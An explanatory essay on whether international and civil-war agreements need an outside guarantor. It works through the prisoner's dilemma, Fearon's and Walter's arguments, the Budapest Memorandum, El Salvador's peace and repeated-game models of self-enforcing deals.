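# Whether international commitments need a third-party guarantor to hold

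## What a commitment problem is and what third parties can do about it

Two rivals, such as two states or a government and a rebel army, face a commitment problem when both prefer a deal to a fight but know in advance that at least one of them will later gain by breaking the deal. As a result, they may never reach a deal, or they may reach one that later collapses. Scholars and diplomats disagree about the remedy. Some hold that an outside power must back the agreement with a threat of force. Others think that well-chosen terms can make an agreement hold by itself, or that a mediator who cannot punish anyone is often enough.

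James Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, illustrates the problem with two gunslingers. Each would most like to shoot the other in the back, at no risk to himself, but prefers living in peace to a gunfight. The obvious bargain is to leave each other alone. They could make that bargain if the town had an effective sheriff, but without one, neither has any reason to believe the other's promise.

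### The prisoner's dilemma

Game theorists describe this kind of problem with a game called the prisoner's dilemma. Two players each decide whether to keep a deal or cheat on it, without seeing the other's choice. The numbers below show how much each player values each outcome.

| | B keeps the deal | B cheats |
|---|---|---|
| A keeps the deal | A gets 3, B gets 3 | A gets 0, B gets 5 |
| A cheats | A gets 5, B gets 0 | A gets 1, B gets 1 |

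The four payoffs have conventional letters: T (temptation) is 5, R (reward) is 3, P (punishment) is 1 and S (the "sucker's payoff") is 0.

If B keeps the deal, A gets 5 by cheating and 3 by keeping it. If B cheats, A gets 1 by cheating and 0 by keeping it. A does better by cheating either way. The same is true for B, so both cheat and get 1 each when they could have had 3 each. This happens even if neither is malicious or badly informed. Exchanging solemn promises beforehand doesn't help, because promises don't change the payoffs.

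The table gives each player two motives to cheat, greed (5 beats 3) and fear (1 beats 0), and an outsider can act on either. Suppose a sheriff fines every cheater. Any fine above 2 pushes the temptation payoff below 3 and the payoff from mutual cheating below 0, so keeping the deal becomes the better choice whatever the other player does. Now suppose the sheriff instead protects victims, raising S from 0 to 2. Fear disappears, but each player would still cheat a partner who was sure to cooperate. Protection is enough on its own only when it also removes the gain from cheating, as a garrison does if it makes an attack fail. *The Critical Barrier to Civil War Settlement* (Barbara Walter, 1997) describes a guarantor's task in the same terms, as ensuring that cheating no longer has a higher payoff than carrying out the agreement.

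The table also helps distinguish verification from enforcement, which people often confuse. Verification means procedures for learning whether the other party is keeping the agreement. Enforcement means action that penalizes or prevents violations, whoever takes it. If the sheriff sets the fine at 4 but catches half of all cheaters, the expected fine is 2, and a player facing a cooperative partner is indifferent between cheating and cooperating. If he catches every cheater but fines none of them, the payoff from cheating stays at 5. Detection may still matter in that case, because when the same parties deal with each other repeatedly, the victim can punish the cheater by refusing to cooperate next time. Fearon notes that this cannot help the gunslingers, because a dead victim cannot retaliate.

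### Three reasons why bargaining fails

Broken promises are only one of the things that can stop rivals from settling. Fearon starts with a more general puzzle, which is why states fight when a deal could leave both better off. Suppose two states must divide $100, and each can instead go to war at a cost of $20, with an even chance of winning the whole sum. War is then worth $30 to each of them (half of 100, less 20), so both do better with any split that gives each at least $31. More generally, let p be state A's chance of winning, and c_A and c_B the two sides' costs of war as shares of the prize. A gains from any share larger than p − c_A, and B gains as long as A's share stays below p + c_B. The range between those limits, called the bargaining range, is c_A + c_B wide. So whenever war costs something, there should be a deal that both sides prefer to it, provided that they can divide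 the prize freely and neither is risk-seeking.

One explanation for war is that states have private information and a reason to lie about it. If each state feels certain of victory, each values war at $80, and no division of $100 will satisfy both. Fearon's example is the 1904 war between Russia and Japan. Russian leaders were nearly sure they would win. The Japanese chief of staff, who had much better intelligence, put Japan's chances at fifty-fifty if it attacked at once. Japan could not just tell the Russians how strong it was, because they would have had no reason to believe it, and revealing how it planned to attack would have ruined the plan.

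Another possible answer is that the parties cannot divide what they are fighting over. Two princes cannot both sit on the Spanish throne. Fearon accepts the logic but finds it the least convincing of the three explanations, because states can usually add money or other issues to the bargain, or even draw lots, as he reports Mafia families have done to share out construction contracts. Robert Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, goes further and argues that indivisibility is not a separate cause at all. Even when the prize is indivisible, there are agreements that both sides prefer to war, but they lack a way to bind themselves to one. For example, both princes might prefer drawing lots to a war at the same odds, but the loser could still raise an army afterward.

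That leaves the commitment problem, which can arise even when both sides know everything and can divide the prize as they like. In the $100 example, if whoever attacks first wins 80 per cent of the time, a surprise attack is worth $60 to either state ($80 in expected winnings less $20 in war costs). Each would therefore need more than $60 to keep the peace, but there is only $100 to divide. Both would still prefer an even split to a war with even odds, but neither can trust the other to stick to the split. In Fearon's general version, no peace is self-enforcing if a state's chance of winning is higher when it strikes first than when it strikes second by more than the two sides' combined costs of war.

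Fearon doubts that first-strike advantages often cause war on their own. Even in July 1914, when European leaders held extreme views about the value of striking first, he does not find them reasoning that war was unavoidable whatever the diplomats arranged. First-strike advantages more plausibly shrink the bargaining range and worsen other bargaining problems. Fearon considers preventive war more important in practice. A rising state cannot credibly promise not to use its strength later, so its declining rival attacks while it still can. A similar problem arises when states negotiate over a source of power, such as high ground on a border, because whoever gives it up will be weaker in the next negotiation. Powell finds the same mechanism in all of these cases, a large, rapid shift in the distribution of power that the side gaining from it cannot credibly promise not to exploit.

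The remedy for a war depends on its cause. A third party can resolve a war of misjudgement by helping rivals learn the truth about each other, but they may learn that the other side cannot be trusted. In Powell's example, the British government began the 1930s unsure what Hitler wanted, and as it learned more, it became more certain that it would rather fight than satisfy him.

Anarchy, as international relations scholars use the term, underlies commitment problems between states. Fearon defines it as "the absence of an authority capable of policing agreements." A company can take a defaulting supplier to court, but a government whose treaty partner defaults has no comparable authority to call on. Fearon also argues that anarchy explains less than people think, because the freedom to break an agreement makes it fail only if one of the states also has an incentive to break it. States have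 also found many ways to cope with anarchy. Walter lists early-warning systems, inspections, buffer zones, alliances, trade ties and the threat to retaliate in kind.

### What third parties do

Third parties can help in many ways short of enforcing an agreement. The table lists their roles by how much power over the parties each requires, from least to most.

| Role | What the third party does | What this can change |
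|---|---|---|
| Carry messages | Passes offers and replies between sides that will not meet | What each side knows of the other's position |
| Propose terms | Drafts a settlement and puts it to both | Which of several acceptable deals they choose |
| Monitor | Watches whether each side complies and reports the findings | The chance that cheating stays hidden |
| Pay or withhold aid | Rewards compliance, or cuts off support after a violation | The value of keeping the deal (R) or of cheating (T) |
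| Arbitrate | Issues a decision that both sides have agreed to accept | Who gets what |
| Station peacekeepers | Puts troops between or among the parties | How easy a surprise attack is |
| Promise to fight | Undertakes to defend a victim or punish a violator by force | The cheater's gain (T) and the victim's loss (S) |

Mediation is help with the negotiation, so it covers the top two rows. A mediator may also monitor compliance or provide money, but it is still a non-guaranteeing mediator unless it promises to enforce the result. Money can be an important tool. When Ukraine gave up the nuclear weapons it had inherited from the Soviet Union, the United States helped dismantle 176 missile complexes and 44 bombers and underwrote deliveries of reactor fuel to compensate Ukraine for the uranium in the warheads (Mariana Budjeryn and Matthew Bunn, *Budapest Memorandum at 25*, 2020).

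Arbitration is hard to place on the scale. In game-theory models, the arbitrator's decision binds the disputants once they have accepted arbitration, but a real government that loses a case can refuse to comply. The disputants therefore have the same commitment problem with the ruling that they had with the treaty.

Peacekeeping covers a wide range of the scale, and the word "guarantee" is not always used for the same part of it. Stefanie Dwyer's *Window for Peace* (2017), a dissertation on how outsiders support civil-war settlements, sorts peace operations by what they do for parties carrying out the dangerous parts of an agreement, such as disarming. Observers, usually unarmed or lightly armed, provide transparency, as a United Nations mission did in Angola in 1991. Support missions give practical help; a later mission in Angola helped set up quartering areas for fighters who had disarmed.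 Enforcement missions may use force to make the parties comply, and Dwyer's example is Liberia in 2003. She calls all three "guarantees", but grants that a stricter definition would include only missions authorized to use force to protect the parties.

In the stricter and clearer usage, a third-party guarantee is an outsider's promise to protect the parties or punish a violator, by force if necessary. Observers who can only write reports are not guarantors. But according to Dwyer, Walter's later study of 72 civil wars also counted offers to verify compliance as guarantees. Dwyer also distinguishes between giving a guarantee and fulfilling it. A promised force may arrive late, be too small, or never arrive.

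### Guarantees and assurances

The word "guarantee" is often also used for an assurance, a weaker promise to respect or support a party's security without a duty to defend it. The best-known example accompanied Ukraine's nuclear disarmament. Budjeryn and Bunn report that Ukrainian leaders pressed Washington for robust, legally binding guarantees, but the Americans did not want new security commitments. The compromise was a set of assurances, the *Budapest Memorandum* (1994), which Ukraine, Russia, Britain and the United States signed that December. The three outside powers pledged to respect Ukraine's borders and to refrain from force. They also reaffirmed that they would refrain from economic coercion and would seek immediate action by the UN Security Council to assist Ukraine in certain cases of aggression.

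A guarantee differs from an assurance mainly in carrying a duty to defend. In Brookings' *One more time on avoiding a new Cold War*, a security guarantee means what NATO allies have, a commitment to use American military force in their defence. Alexei Hoffman, in *Assurances Are Not Guarantees*, instead distinguishes an assurance, which specifies what a state will not do, from a guarantee, which implies what it will do. The Security Council clause does not fit that rule, since going to the Council is something a state does. When Russia seized Crimea in 2014, the United States and Britain took the matter to the Council, where Russia vetoed the resolution. Budjeryn and Bunn conclude that the two governments had fulfilled the letter of their promise. Still, the wording had left room to hope for more. Hoffman points out that the equally authentic Russian and Ukrainian texts use words that mean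 "guarantees", although American officials had read a statement into the negotiating record that the term carried only the weaker English sense.

*"Security Guarantees" for Ukraine* (Public International Law & Policy Group, 2025) cites an example of the stronger sort of promise, the 1953 treaty under which the United States undertook to defend South Korea and has kept forces there since. The bilateral agreements that Ukraine's partners signed after Russia's full-scale invasion are in between. They promise military aid at no less than its wartime level, which the Carnegie Endowment (2024) judges much more robust than the 1994 text. But they do not oblige any partner to send troops, so they too fall short of a guarantee.

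### What "needed" can mean

The statement that international commitments need a guarantor can mean several things, and evidence for one of them may be no evidence for another.

A guarantee might be needed to get the parties to sign a deal, or to make the deal last once they have. When Ukraine disarmed, a guarantee was evidently not needed for the signature, but it may have been needed to make the deal last. According to the legal-affairs site Lawfare, Ukraine's parliament refused to accept anything less than legally binding guarantees, Washington and Moscow both resisted ironclad American ones, and deliberately ambiguous wording broke the deadlock. Ukraine signed without a guarantee and handed over the warheads, and Russia broke its side of the bargain twenty years later. That breach alone doesn't show whether a guarantee would have kept Russian troops out of Crimea, because the guarantor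 might not have intervened. Both needs also appear in arguments about how to end the war that followed. *Guaranteeing Ukraine's Security*, from Stanford's research centre CISAC, gives two reasons for strong guarantees: Ukrainians need confidence that Russia will not rearm and attack again, and they are unlikely even to consider giving up territory unless they believe the rest of the country will be safe.

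The claim that guarantees are necessary needs a different test from the claim that they merely help. A single durable agreement without a guarantee would refute the first claim but would say little about the second, which has to be tested by comparing how long similar deals last with and without a guarantor. Walter makes both claims when she argues that civil-war settlements depend on outside enforcement. She writes that talks without a third party "usually failed", which is a claim about frequency, and that "only then does cooperation become possible", which is a claim about necessity.

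Finally, the claim may cover every agreement or only some kinds. Walter confines hers to civil wars, where peace requires the two armies to disband or merge. States at peace with each other keep a fallback defence, meaning the ability to protect themselves or retaliate if the agreement breaks down. She argues that states often accept the risk of being cheated because a state with strong defences and active forces would be no worse off after a surprise attack than before the settlement. In the payoff table, such a state gets close to 1 when the other side cheats, while a rebel army that has already disarmed gets 0.

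## The argument that only an outside guarantor can make peace hold

Only 20 per cent of the 41 civil wars that Walter counts as ending between 1940 and 1990 ended in a negotiated settlement, against 55 per cent of interstate wars. Yet the enemies in civil wars often found terms that both sides would accept. In 17 of the 41 wars they held serious formal talks, and in 16 of those 17 they drafted at least a ceasefire. Walter (1999), in *Designing Transitions from Civil War*, finds that in 13 of the 17 they also agreed on the issues behind the war. In five of those 13 they went back to fighting.

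She argues that enemies who can compromise on land reform or majority rule may still have no safe way to lay down their arms.

### The five premises

Her argument has five premises:

1. To end a civil war by negotiation, the two sides must give up their separate armies and form one state with one military.
2. A side that has disarmed can no longer punish the other for cheating, or survive an attack.
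3. Disarming in stages, or in step with the other side, postpones this exposure but does not remove it.
4. New courts, police forces and parliaments are too weak to protect anyone in the meantime.
5. An outsider with enough force can protect the sides during the transition, so that cheating no longer pays.

Walter concludes that outside guarantees are necessary for a settlement but not sufficient, since no guarantor can make peace between sides that still prefer to fight. She argues by elimination. Premises 2 to 4 rule out the ways the parties might protect themselves, so one workable method missing from her list would undo the conclusion.

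If Premise 1 is right, separatist wars should be easier to settle than others, because rebels who win their own state can keep their army. Only one of the seven separatist wars in Walter's data ended in a settlement, and that one, in Sudan, produced a federation instead of a new state. Walter suggests that governments refuse to give up territory because it would make them look like easy targets. That explanation may be true, but it has nothing to do with disarmament. Several lasting settlements also left both sides with some arms. In Nicaragua, the Contra rebels were to police 23 zones covering a fifth of the country. Walter herself observes that sides allowed to keep visible weapons were more likely to carry out their promises.

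There is good evidence that armed groups fear what premise 2 describes. Robert Mugabe, who led rebels against white rule in Rhodesia (now Zimbabwe), said in 1977 that he would rather control the army and let his opponent Ian Smith have every seat in parliament than the reverse. It is less clear that this fear must always prevent a deal. Walter writes that even a disarmament plan that was 95 per cent safe might be unacceptable. But with the payoffs used earlier for the prisoner's dilemma, a 95 per cent chance of 3 and a 5 per cent chance of 0 is worth 2.85, far more than the 1 that each side gets from mutual cheating. For refusal to make sense, being cheated would have to be worth less than −37. Perhaps a massacre is that bad, but losing a war can also end in a massacre, so fear of one is also a reason to stop fighting. Premise 2 is therefore strongest for a group that is safe while it fights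 but would be helpless once it stopped.

Premise 3 depends on each side having trouble verifying that the other has disarmed. Two armies of ten brigades each could disband one brigade a month, each waiting for proof that the other has done the same. Neither would ever be more than one brigade behind, and after ten months neither would have anything left to attack with. The scheme fails only if one side cheats without being caught. Walter thinks this is likely, since weapons are easy to buy and hide, and a side could appear to disband while keeping its best regiments on alert. If inspectors could find those regiments early, the other side would still have brigades to respond with. She also considers whether a side could prove its good faith by making a sacrifice, and answers that disarming first would be too dangerous, while safer gestures are too easy to fake.

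She gives three reasons for premise 4. The party that wins the first election will build the new courts and ministries, and can shape them to suit itself. Democratic habits take years to form, while a rival intent on seizing power would act quickly. People exhausted by war may accept a dictator if the alternative is more fighting. The loser of the first election therefore cannot count on a second. This argument is plausible for countries with little history of democracy, including most of those in her study, but it concerns institutions that are supposed to restrain a strong army. It does not rule out a deal that weakens the army itself.

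Premise 5 holds only if the sides believe the guarantor. Walter says this requires the guarantor to have an interest in the outcome, enough force and a visible sign of resolve. In 1979 Britain agreed to station 1,200 Commonwealth soldiers in Zimbabwe, including at the assembly points where Mugabe's fighters were gathering. Walter concedes that a force of roughly this size could not have stopped a determined attack. The soldiers acted as a tripwire, because attacking the guerrillas would have meant a confrontation with Britain. Mugabe later called their presence "really vital".

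### What the 41 wars show

Outsiders guaranteed six of the 17 negotiations, and all six produced a lasting settlement. Of the 11 without a guarantee, two did.

| | Lasting settlement | Return to war |
|---|---|---|
| Talks with a guarantee | 6 | 0 |
| Talks without a guarantee | 2 | 9 |

In this study, Walter defines a guarantee as any explicit or implicit promise by an outside power to protect the adversaries while they carry out the treaty. She calls it weak if the guarantor's leader or envoy publicly promised to intervene but sent no troops, moderate if at least 500 soldiers arrived before implementation began, and strong if there were at least 10,000. She counts a settlement as successful if all the combatants had bargained over it, the opposition survived as a party able to bargain, and the war stopped for at least five years.

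Chance is a poor explanation for this pattern, even with only 17 cases. If outsiders had assigned six guarantees at random among the 17 talks, all six would have fallen among the eight successes about once in 440 tries.

These are the eight settlements that lasted:

| Settlement | Outside guarantee | Terms between the parties |
|---|---|---|
| Colombia, 1958 | None | Equal division of posts, alternating presidency |
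| Yemen, 1970 | None | Detailed but unwritten political and military terms |
| Sudan, 1972 | Weak: a promise from Ethiopia's emperor | Southern regional government, southern army command split equally |
| Dominican Republic, 1965 | Moderate | Extensive power-sharing |
| Zimbabwe, 1979 | Moderate: 1,200 Commonwealth soldiers | A fifth of lower-house seats for whites, who also kept control of the air force |
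| Nicaragua, 1989 | Moderate: 800 Venezuelan paratroopers and 260 unarmed UN peacekeepers | Self-governing zones for the Contras |
| Lebanon, 1958 | Strong: about 14,000 American troops | A cabinet of two government and two opposition leaders |
| Lebanon, 1976 | Strong: about 30,000 Syrian troops | Security terms only |

Colombia and Yemen are exceptions to the rule that talks need a guarantor, but Walter argues that they support her reasoning. In Colombia, small bands of armed peasants did most of the fighting, while the national army stayed largely out of it. In Yemen, the royalists had no regular army and had to bargain with tribal leaders for men before each large operation. Once the leaders in either country made peace, they could buy the loyalty of the generals or the tribes. Neither side had an army to disband, so neither had to go through a period when it was vulnerable. This fits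 premise 1 well, though Walter was explaining two results she already knew.

The perfect record of the guaranteed talks depends on how Walter classified a few cases. In Sudan, the guarantee was little more than Emperor Haile Selassie's statement that his government was committed to the rebels' security, plus a personal promise that returning fighters would not suffer reprisals. By a strict definition, that is closer to an assurance. In Chad in 1979, three African states were to send a force to enforce the ceasefire, but it did not arrive on schedule and the settlement collapsed. Walter counts Chad as having no guarantee, although it could also count as a guarantee that failed. She treats the 1976 agreement in Lebanon as a success, but historians commonly date the civil war there from 1975 to 1990. Reclassifying all three cases would leave four successes in six guaranteed talks and three in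 the 11 others. Guaranteed talks still do better, but a gap at least that large would arise by chance about one time in seven.

Walter writes in a footnote that she counted massive ground forces as a guarantee if they brought peace to a country otherwise at war. That makes the outcome part of the definition, so the two "strong" cases, both in Lebanon, could hardly have counted against her argument.

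Walter's tests of rival explanations are still informative. Long and deadly wars were more likely to lead to talks, but once talks had begun, their success was not affected by the war's length, its death toll, ethnic division, or how easily the country could be split. Apart from guarantees, only a military stalemate made success significantly more likely. Walter suggests that stalemates reassure both sides, since armies that cannot beat each other have less to fear from a surprise attack. Mediation made no measurable difference, and four of the eight settlements were reached without a direct mediator.

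### Power-sharing as a second commitment problem

Even if a guarantor protects both sides while they disarm, one side can still end up in control of the state after the guarantor leaves. Walter treats this as a second commitment problem. Each side will demand a share of power as a condition for peace but would rather govern alone. An election cannot solve this problem if the winner might abolish elections, so the parties want places in government that do not depend on votes. They may write quotas of ministries into the treaty, share the presidency, or fill the new army with equal numbers from each side.

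Such terms can partly make up for a weak guarantee. In the table of settlements, Sudan had the weakest guarantee and some of the most detailed internal terms. The 1976 agreement in Lebanon had the largest foreign force behind it and did not address the country's political and religious differences. But Walter does not believe internal terms can fully replace a guarantor. In Nigeria, the government offered the Ibo population an amnesty, a fair share of public jobs and mostly Ibo police in their own areas, but the Ibo still feared persecution too much to settle.

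Her later book, the study of 72 civil wars, gives power-sharing a bigger role. It divides peacemaking into three stages: starting talks, striking a bargain and carrying it out. The costs of the war and the rebels' goals help to explain why talks start. A stalemate, territorial goals and mediation help the sides to reach a bargain. She finds that carrying it out depends most on a third party's guarantee of security during demobilization and a pact that guarantees each side a share of political, military or territorial power. Mediation, which seemed to be of little use in the 1997 results, therefore does help enemies to reach agreements, although making those agreements last is a separate task.

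### Did the guarantors choose easy cases?

Governments are reluctant to risk soldiers' lives for a treaty they expect to collapse, so they may offer guarantees only where peace is likely anyway. The guarantees would then coincide with success without causing it. Walter raises this objection and answers it in two ways.

First, she drops the 24 wars without serious negotiations, which had no realistic chance of a settlement. Guarantees remain strongly associated with success among the other 17 (a correlation of 0.78, where 1 is a perfect match). But some of the remaining talks may still have been much more promising than others, and the guarantors may have known which.

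Her second answer is that in many of the talks, the parties settled their political differences first and then got stuck on security. If the guaranteed settlements would have succeeded anyway, the parties should have signed at that point without worrying about outside protection. The Sudanese rebels delayed signing until Haile Selassie had given his word. Uganda's 1985 accord divided up the military council and created a new national army, but Britain and Canada declined to join the proposed peacekeeping force, and nobody carried out the terms.

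The delay in Sudan is good evidence, because the rebels acted as though the promise mattered to them. Uganda is more ambiguous. The accord may have failed because Britain and Canada stayed away, or they may have stayed away because they expected it to fail. Case histories alone can't separate these explanations, and later researchers have turned to larger samples and other statistical methods.

### El Salvador, a peace without a forceful guarantee

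Peceny and Stanley (2001), in *Liberal Social Reconstruction and the Resolution of Civil Wars in Central America*, argue that outsiders can also end civil wars without force, by promoting liberal democracy. They say democratic norms and institutions change how former enemies see themselves and each other. In their comparison, Nicaragua had the strongest security guarantees but became less stable than El Salvador and Guatemala, which had no forceful guarantees.

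El Salvador is a useful test of Walter's findings because she did not use it to reach them. She left it out in 1997 because its peace was not yet five years old, but wrote that her findings, if robust, should apply to it too. The government and the FMLN, a left-wing guerrilla movement, made peace in 1992 after more than a decade of war. According to the German research centre BICC, nearly 8,000 FMLN fighters demobilized, along with 6,450 other members whom the UN classed as politicians or injured non-combatants. The rebels gave up their army while the government kept one, which left them exposed in the way premise 2 describes.

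In return, the government shrank the military, put it under civilian control and confined it to national defence, the United States Institute of Peace (USIP) reports in *El Salvador*. It eventually purged senior officers too. The accords also dissolved three security forces that had been under military oversight. These changes reduced the government's means of attacking the rebels, and UN observers monitored how the parties carried out the agreement, but no foreign power promised to fight for the rebels if the government attacked.

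The peace in El Salvador lasted. Twenty years later, Project Syndicate's *The Political Economy of Peace* (2012) described power as having passed smoothly between the FMLN and its right-wing rival, ARENA. By the definitions in Walter's 1997 article, this was a lasting settlement, without a guarantee, between organized forces that had to disarm, so her explanation for Colombia and Yemen does not cover it.

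Walter's theory could still fit El Salvador, which had UN observers, because she later wrote that the third party's task is to "verify or enforce" demobilization. But this broader version of the theory would be much weaker. In 1997 she wrote that observers without military backing would do little good, and even in 1999 she doubted that groups would trust early detection to keep them safe. If observers are enough, the parties may need reliable information more than they need a protector.

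El Salvador does not show that the two sides could have made peace hold without outside help. The UN mediated the talks, and the United States had been the main financial backer of the Salvadoran military, as the Center for Global Development notes. A foreign government that pays for an army has influence over it even if it promises the rebels nothing. Peceny and Stanley themselves say that local leaders adopted democratic norms in response to international pressures and opportunities.

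There is also reason to doubt that democratic norms were the main reason peace held. Christine Wade notes that early studies called the peace process a "remarkable success", while later ones called it flawed or expected it to fail. Charles Call describes a post-war crime wave, which helps explain why many Salvadorans think less of the reforms than foreign observers do. A research summary from GSDRC, a development-research service, finds social exclusion, crime and weak government across post-war Central America, contrary to the liberal theory that peace, democracy and development would reinforce one another. El Salvador remains a counterexample to Walter's 1997 claim because civil war did not resume, despite the crime. But a smaller army and the disbanding of security forces may explain this just as well as a change of values.

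The comparison with Nicaragua is weaker evidence. Outsiders may have sent troops there because the peace was already fragile, which is the reverse of the objection that they choose easy cases. Matanock and Lichtenheld (2022), in *How Does International Intervention Work to Secure Peace Settlements After Civil Conflicts?*, describe an emerging consensus that intervention helps former enemies with their commitment problems, but scholars still disagree about whether military coercion or non-military tools deserve the credit.

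### Why the argument does not carry over to states

Premises 2 to 5 are specific to civil wars only because they follow from premise 1, which does not apply to states that make peace, since they keep their separate armies. Walter points out that a state may even become safer after signing, because it can use the pause to rest and resupply its forces. Treaties that require states to reduce their forces seldom leave them defenceless, and she adds that even states that surrender unconditionally rarely have to disarm as completely as the parties to a civil war.

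The gap between 55 and 20 per cent is consistent with disarmament being the main obstacle, but interstate and civil wars differ in many other ways that could also explain it. The gap may not be permanent either. *Ending Civil Wars*, an article in *International Security*, reports that negotiation has become the preferred way to end civil wars since 1990, although wars that end this way have been more likely to start again than wars that one side won. Keeping an army also does not guarantee a settlement, since 45 per cent of the interstate wars ended without a settlement.

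Walter distinguishes civil wars from wars between states by whether each side can still defend itself if the agreement fails. But a state can also give up that ability in a settlement, for example by ceding the high ground on its border. Her argument for a guarantor applies to such a state to the extent that the concession leaves it unable to defend itself or retaliate.

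## When an agreement can enforce itself

States that keep their armies after signing a deal can punish each other for breaking it. In the prisoner's dilemma, players cheat because they meet only once. If they expect to meet again, a player who cheats today may lose the other's cooperation tomorrow, which can outweigh the gain from cheating. Such a deal is self-enforcing, meaning that each party keeps it because the other's response would leave it worse off if it broke the deal.

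### How patient the parties must be

Suppose A and B play the game every year, with no known last year and the same payoffs as before: 5 for cheating a partner who keeps the deal (T), 3 each if both keep it (R), and 1 each if both cheat (P). Both follow a rule called the grim trigger, which is to keep the deal until the other side cheats and then cheat forever.

Whether the rule works depends on how much the players care about the future. The discount factor, δ, is a number between 0 and 1 that measures how much a payoff next year is worth today. It is below 1 because people are impatient and the relationship might end. If δ is 0.9, a payoff of 1 is worth 0.9 today if it comes next year and 0.81 if it comes the year after. Getting 1 every year forever, starting now, is worth 1/(1 − δ), or 10.

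A player who keeps the deal gets 3 every year, which is worth 30. A player who cheats gets 5 this year and 1 in every later year, which is worth 5 + 9 = 14. Keeping the deal is therefore much better. In general, cheating does not pay as long as

R/(1 − δ) ≥ T + δP/(1 − δ)

Multiplying both sides by 1 − δ and rearranging gives

δ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P)

The numerator is what a cheater gains before the other side reacts, and the denominator is how far the cheater's payoff falls once the other side does. With these payoffs the threshold is 2/4, or 0.5, so two rivals who value next year at least half as much as this year can keep the deal without a third-party guarantor. The sucker's payoff, S, is not in the formula because neither side is cheated while both follow the rule. It would matter a great deal to a player who doubted that the other was following it.

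The calculation also assumes that the victim discovers the cheating at once and retaliates the next year. Let k be the number of periods in which the cheater collects T before retaliation starts, so that k has been 1 until now. The condition becomes

δ^k ≥ (T − R)/(T − P)

At δ = 0.9, the left side is 0.53 for a detection lag of six periods and 0.48 for a lag of seven, so cooperation survives a lag of six periods but not seven. Rivals can therefore keep a treaty on something easy to see, such as missile silos, even if they would break one on something they could hide for a decade.

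Inspectors do not have to catch every violation, though. At δ = 0.9, a constant chance of about 11 per cent a year of exposing a cheater is enough to sustain the deal. The cheater would go undetected for nine years on average, longer than the fixed lag the deal could survive, but it would also risk losing everything in the first year or two.

### The folk theorem and its limits

Cooperation between patient players is one case of the folk theorem, so called because game theorists knew it long before anyone published a proof. In *The Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Discounting or with Incomplete Information*, Drew Fudenberg and Eric Maskin (1986) proved a version in which the players would want to carry out the punishments they threaten. If the players are patient enough, they can sustain any average payoffs that the game makes possible and that give each player more than it could secure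 if the others did their worst. No player gains by departing from the strategies that produce those payoffs. For games with more than two players, Fudenberg and Maskin also had to assume, roughly, that the players can punish one of their number without hurting all the others equally.

In the game above, a player can always secure 1 by cheating, so a steady 3 each qualifies. An arrangement in which B always keeps the deal and A cheats every second year also qualifies, giving A an average of 4 and B an average of 1.5. B accepts this because the alternative is 1. Both sides cheating forever is an equilibrium too. The theorem shows that cooperation is possible, but not that it will happen or that its terms will be fair. The parties still have to choose among many arrangements, and their negotiations are often about that choice.

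Permanent retaliation is also a strange policy for a real government. After a violation, both sides would do better to forgive and start again, and a cheater who expects forgiveness has less to fear. Robert Axelrod, in *The Evolution of Cooperation* (1984), studied a milder rule. He invited researchers to submit computer programs to play the repeated game against each other, with the same payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. Tit for tat, which cooperates first and then copies the other player's last move, won both his tournaments. A milder punishment works only if the players are more patient. Against tit for tat, a player can alternate between cheating and cooperating and collect 5, 0, 5, 0 and so on. For steady cooperation to do at least as well, δ must be at least two-thirds. Tit for tat also handles mistakes badly. If one side wrongly believes that the other has cheated, the two can go on punishing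 each other in turn indefinitely.

Good information therefore matters as much as the will to punish. In *After Hegemony* (1984), Robert Keohane builds an account of international institutions on this point. He argues that states can keep cooperating without a dominant power to make them, partly because institutions define what counts as a violation, make it easier to learn what other states are doing, and link issues so that cheating on one puts cooperation on the others at risk. In the formula, better information shortens k and linked issues make retaliation more painful, but the states still do the punishing themselves.

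### When cheating can win for good

None of this helps a victim who does not survive to retaliate, as in Fearon's gunslinger example. Less extreme cases fall between that example and the ordinary repeated game.

Suppose that cheating brings permanent victory with probability w, and that victory is worth 5 a year. If the attempt fails, the other side retaliates and both get 1 a year. At δ = 0.9, permanent victory from next year on is worth 45 today and permanent retaliation is worth 9. Cheating is then worth

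5 + 45w + 9(1 − w) = 14 + 36w

Keeping the deal is still worth 30, so cooperation holds only while w is at most 16/36, or about 0.44.

More patience barely helps, since the limit on w rises only to 0.5 as δ approaches 1. A patient player fears long retaliation more but also puts a higher value on a lasting victory. A worse outcome for a failed attempt helps more. If failure led to a ruinous war worth 0 a year instead of 1, the deal would hold until w reached about 0.56.

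The parties can also lower w directly by keeping a fallback defence. If a country's nuclear missiles would survive a surprise attack, its rival has almost no chance of winning a permanent victory over it. The rival then has to weigh cheating in the ordinary way, as a short gain followed by a long loss.

### When one side is getting stronger

The payoffs so far have stayed the same from year to year. Fearon's model of preventive war shows what can happen when they change.

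Suppose A and B divide $100 every year. The whole stream is worth $1,000 at a discount factor of δ = 0.9. Either can start a war, which costs each side $100 once and gives the winner the entire stream. This year each has an even chance of winning. Next year A's chance will rise to 70 per cent and stay there.

If B fights now, it can expect half of $1,000 less the $100 cost, or $400. If it waits, a war next year will be worth only $200 (30 per cent of $1,000, less $100). That is the same as $20 a year forever, so from next year A can offer B $20 a year and B will take it. The most A can offer this year is the full $100. Waiting is then worth $100 + 0.9 × $200 = $280 to B, which is less than the $400 it expects from fighting now, so B attacks.

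The war leaves A worse off too, since each side gets $400 from it and would have got $500 from an even split forever. A would gladly promise that split, but next year it would have no reason to keep the promise, because B could punish it only with a war that would leave B no better off than accepting $20 a year. Fearon notes that B also has a commitment problem. If B could bind itself to fight next year unless A kept its word, it would not need to fight now.

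In general, B attacks when

δp₂ − p₁ > c(1 − δ)²

where p₁ and p₂ are A's chances of winning now and later, and c is B's cost of war as a multiple of one year's prize. In the example the left side is 0.13 and the right side is 0.01.

The same rise would be harmless if it were slower. Suppose A's chance goes from 50 to 56, then 63, then 70 per cent in successive years. A can keep B from attacking by giving it $94 in the first year, $97 in the second, $90 in the third and $20 a year after that. Each payment comes while B can still fight for it, so B never has to rely on a distant promise. Powell explains that a fast change rules this out because the side that is weak for now must offer at least as much as its opponent could lock in by fighting. When the change is large, one year's prize cannot cover that amount, and the rest has to be a promise that the weak side will break once it is strong.

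Fearon stresses that the declining state may fight even without expecting an attack, because it fears the peace it would have to accept later. In 1914, German leaders worried that a stronger Russia would pursue a bolder policy in the Balkans and endanger their ally Austria-Hungary. Russia might have liked to promise restraint, but Fearon thinks such a deal would have been too obviously unenforceable to be worth proposing. He does not claim that this fear alone caused the First World War, since German leaders at first hoped that Russia would back down. The essay *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?* applies the same reasoning to a state about to overtake its rivals in AI.

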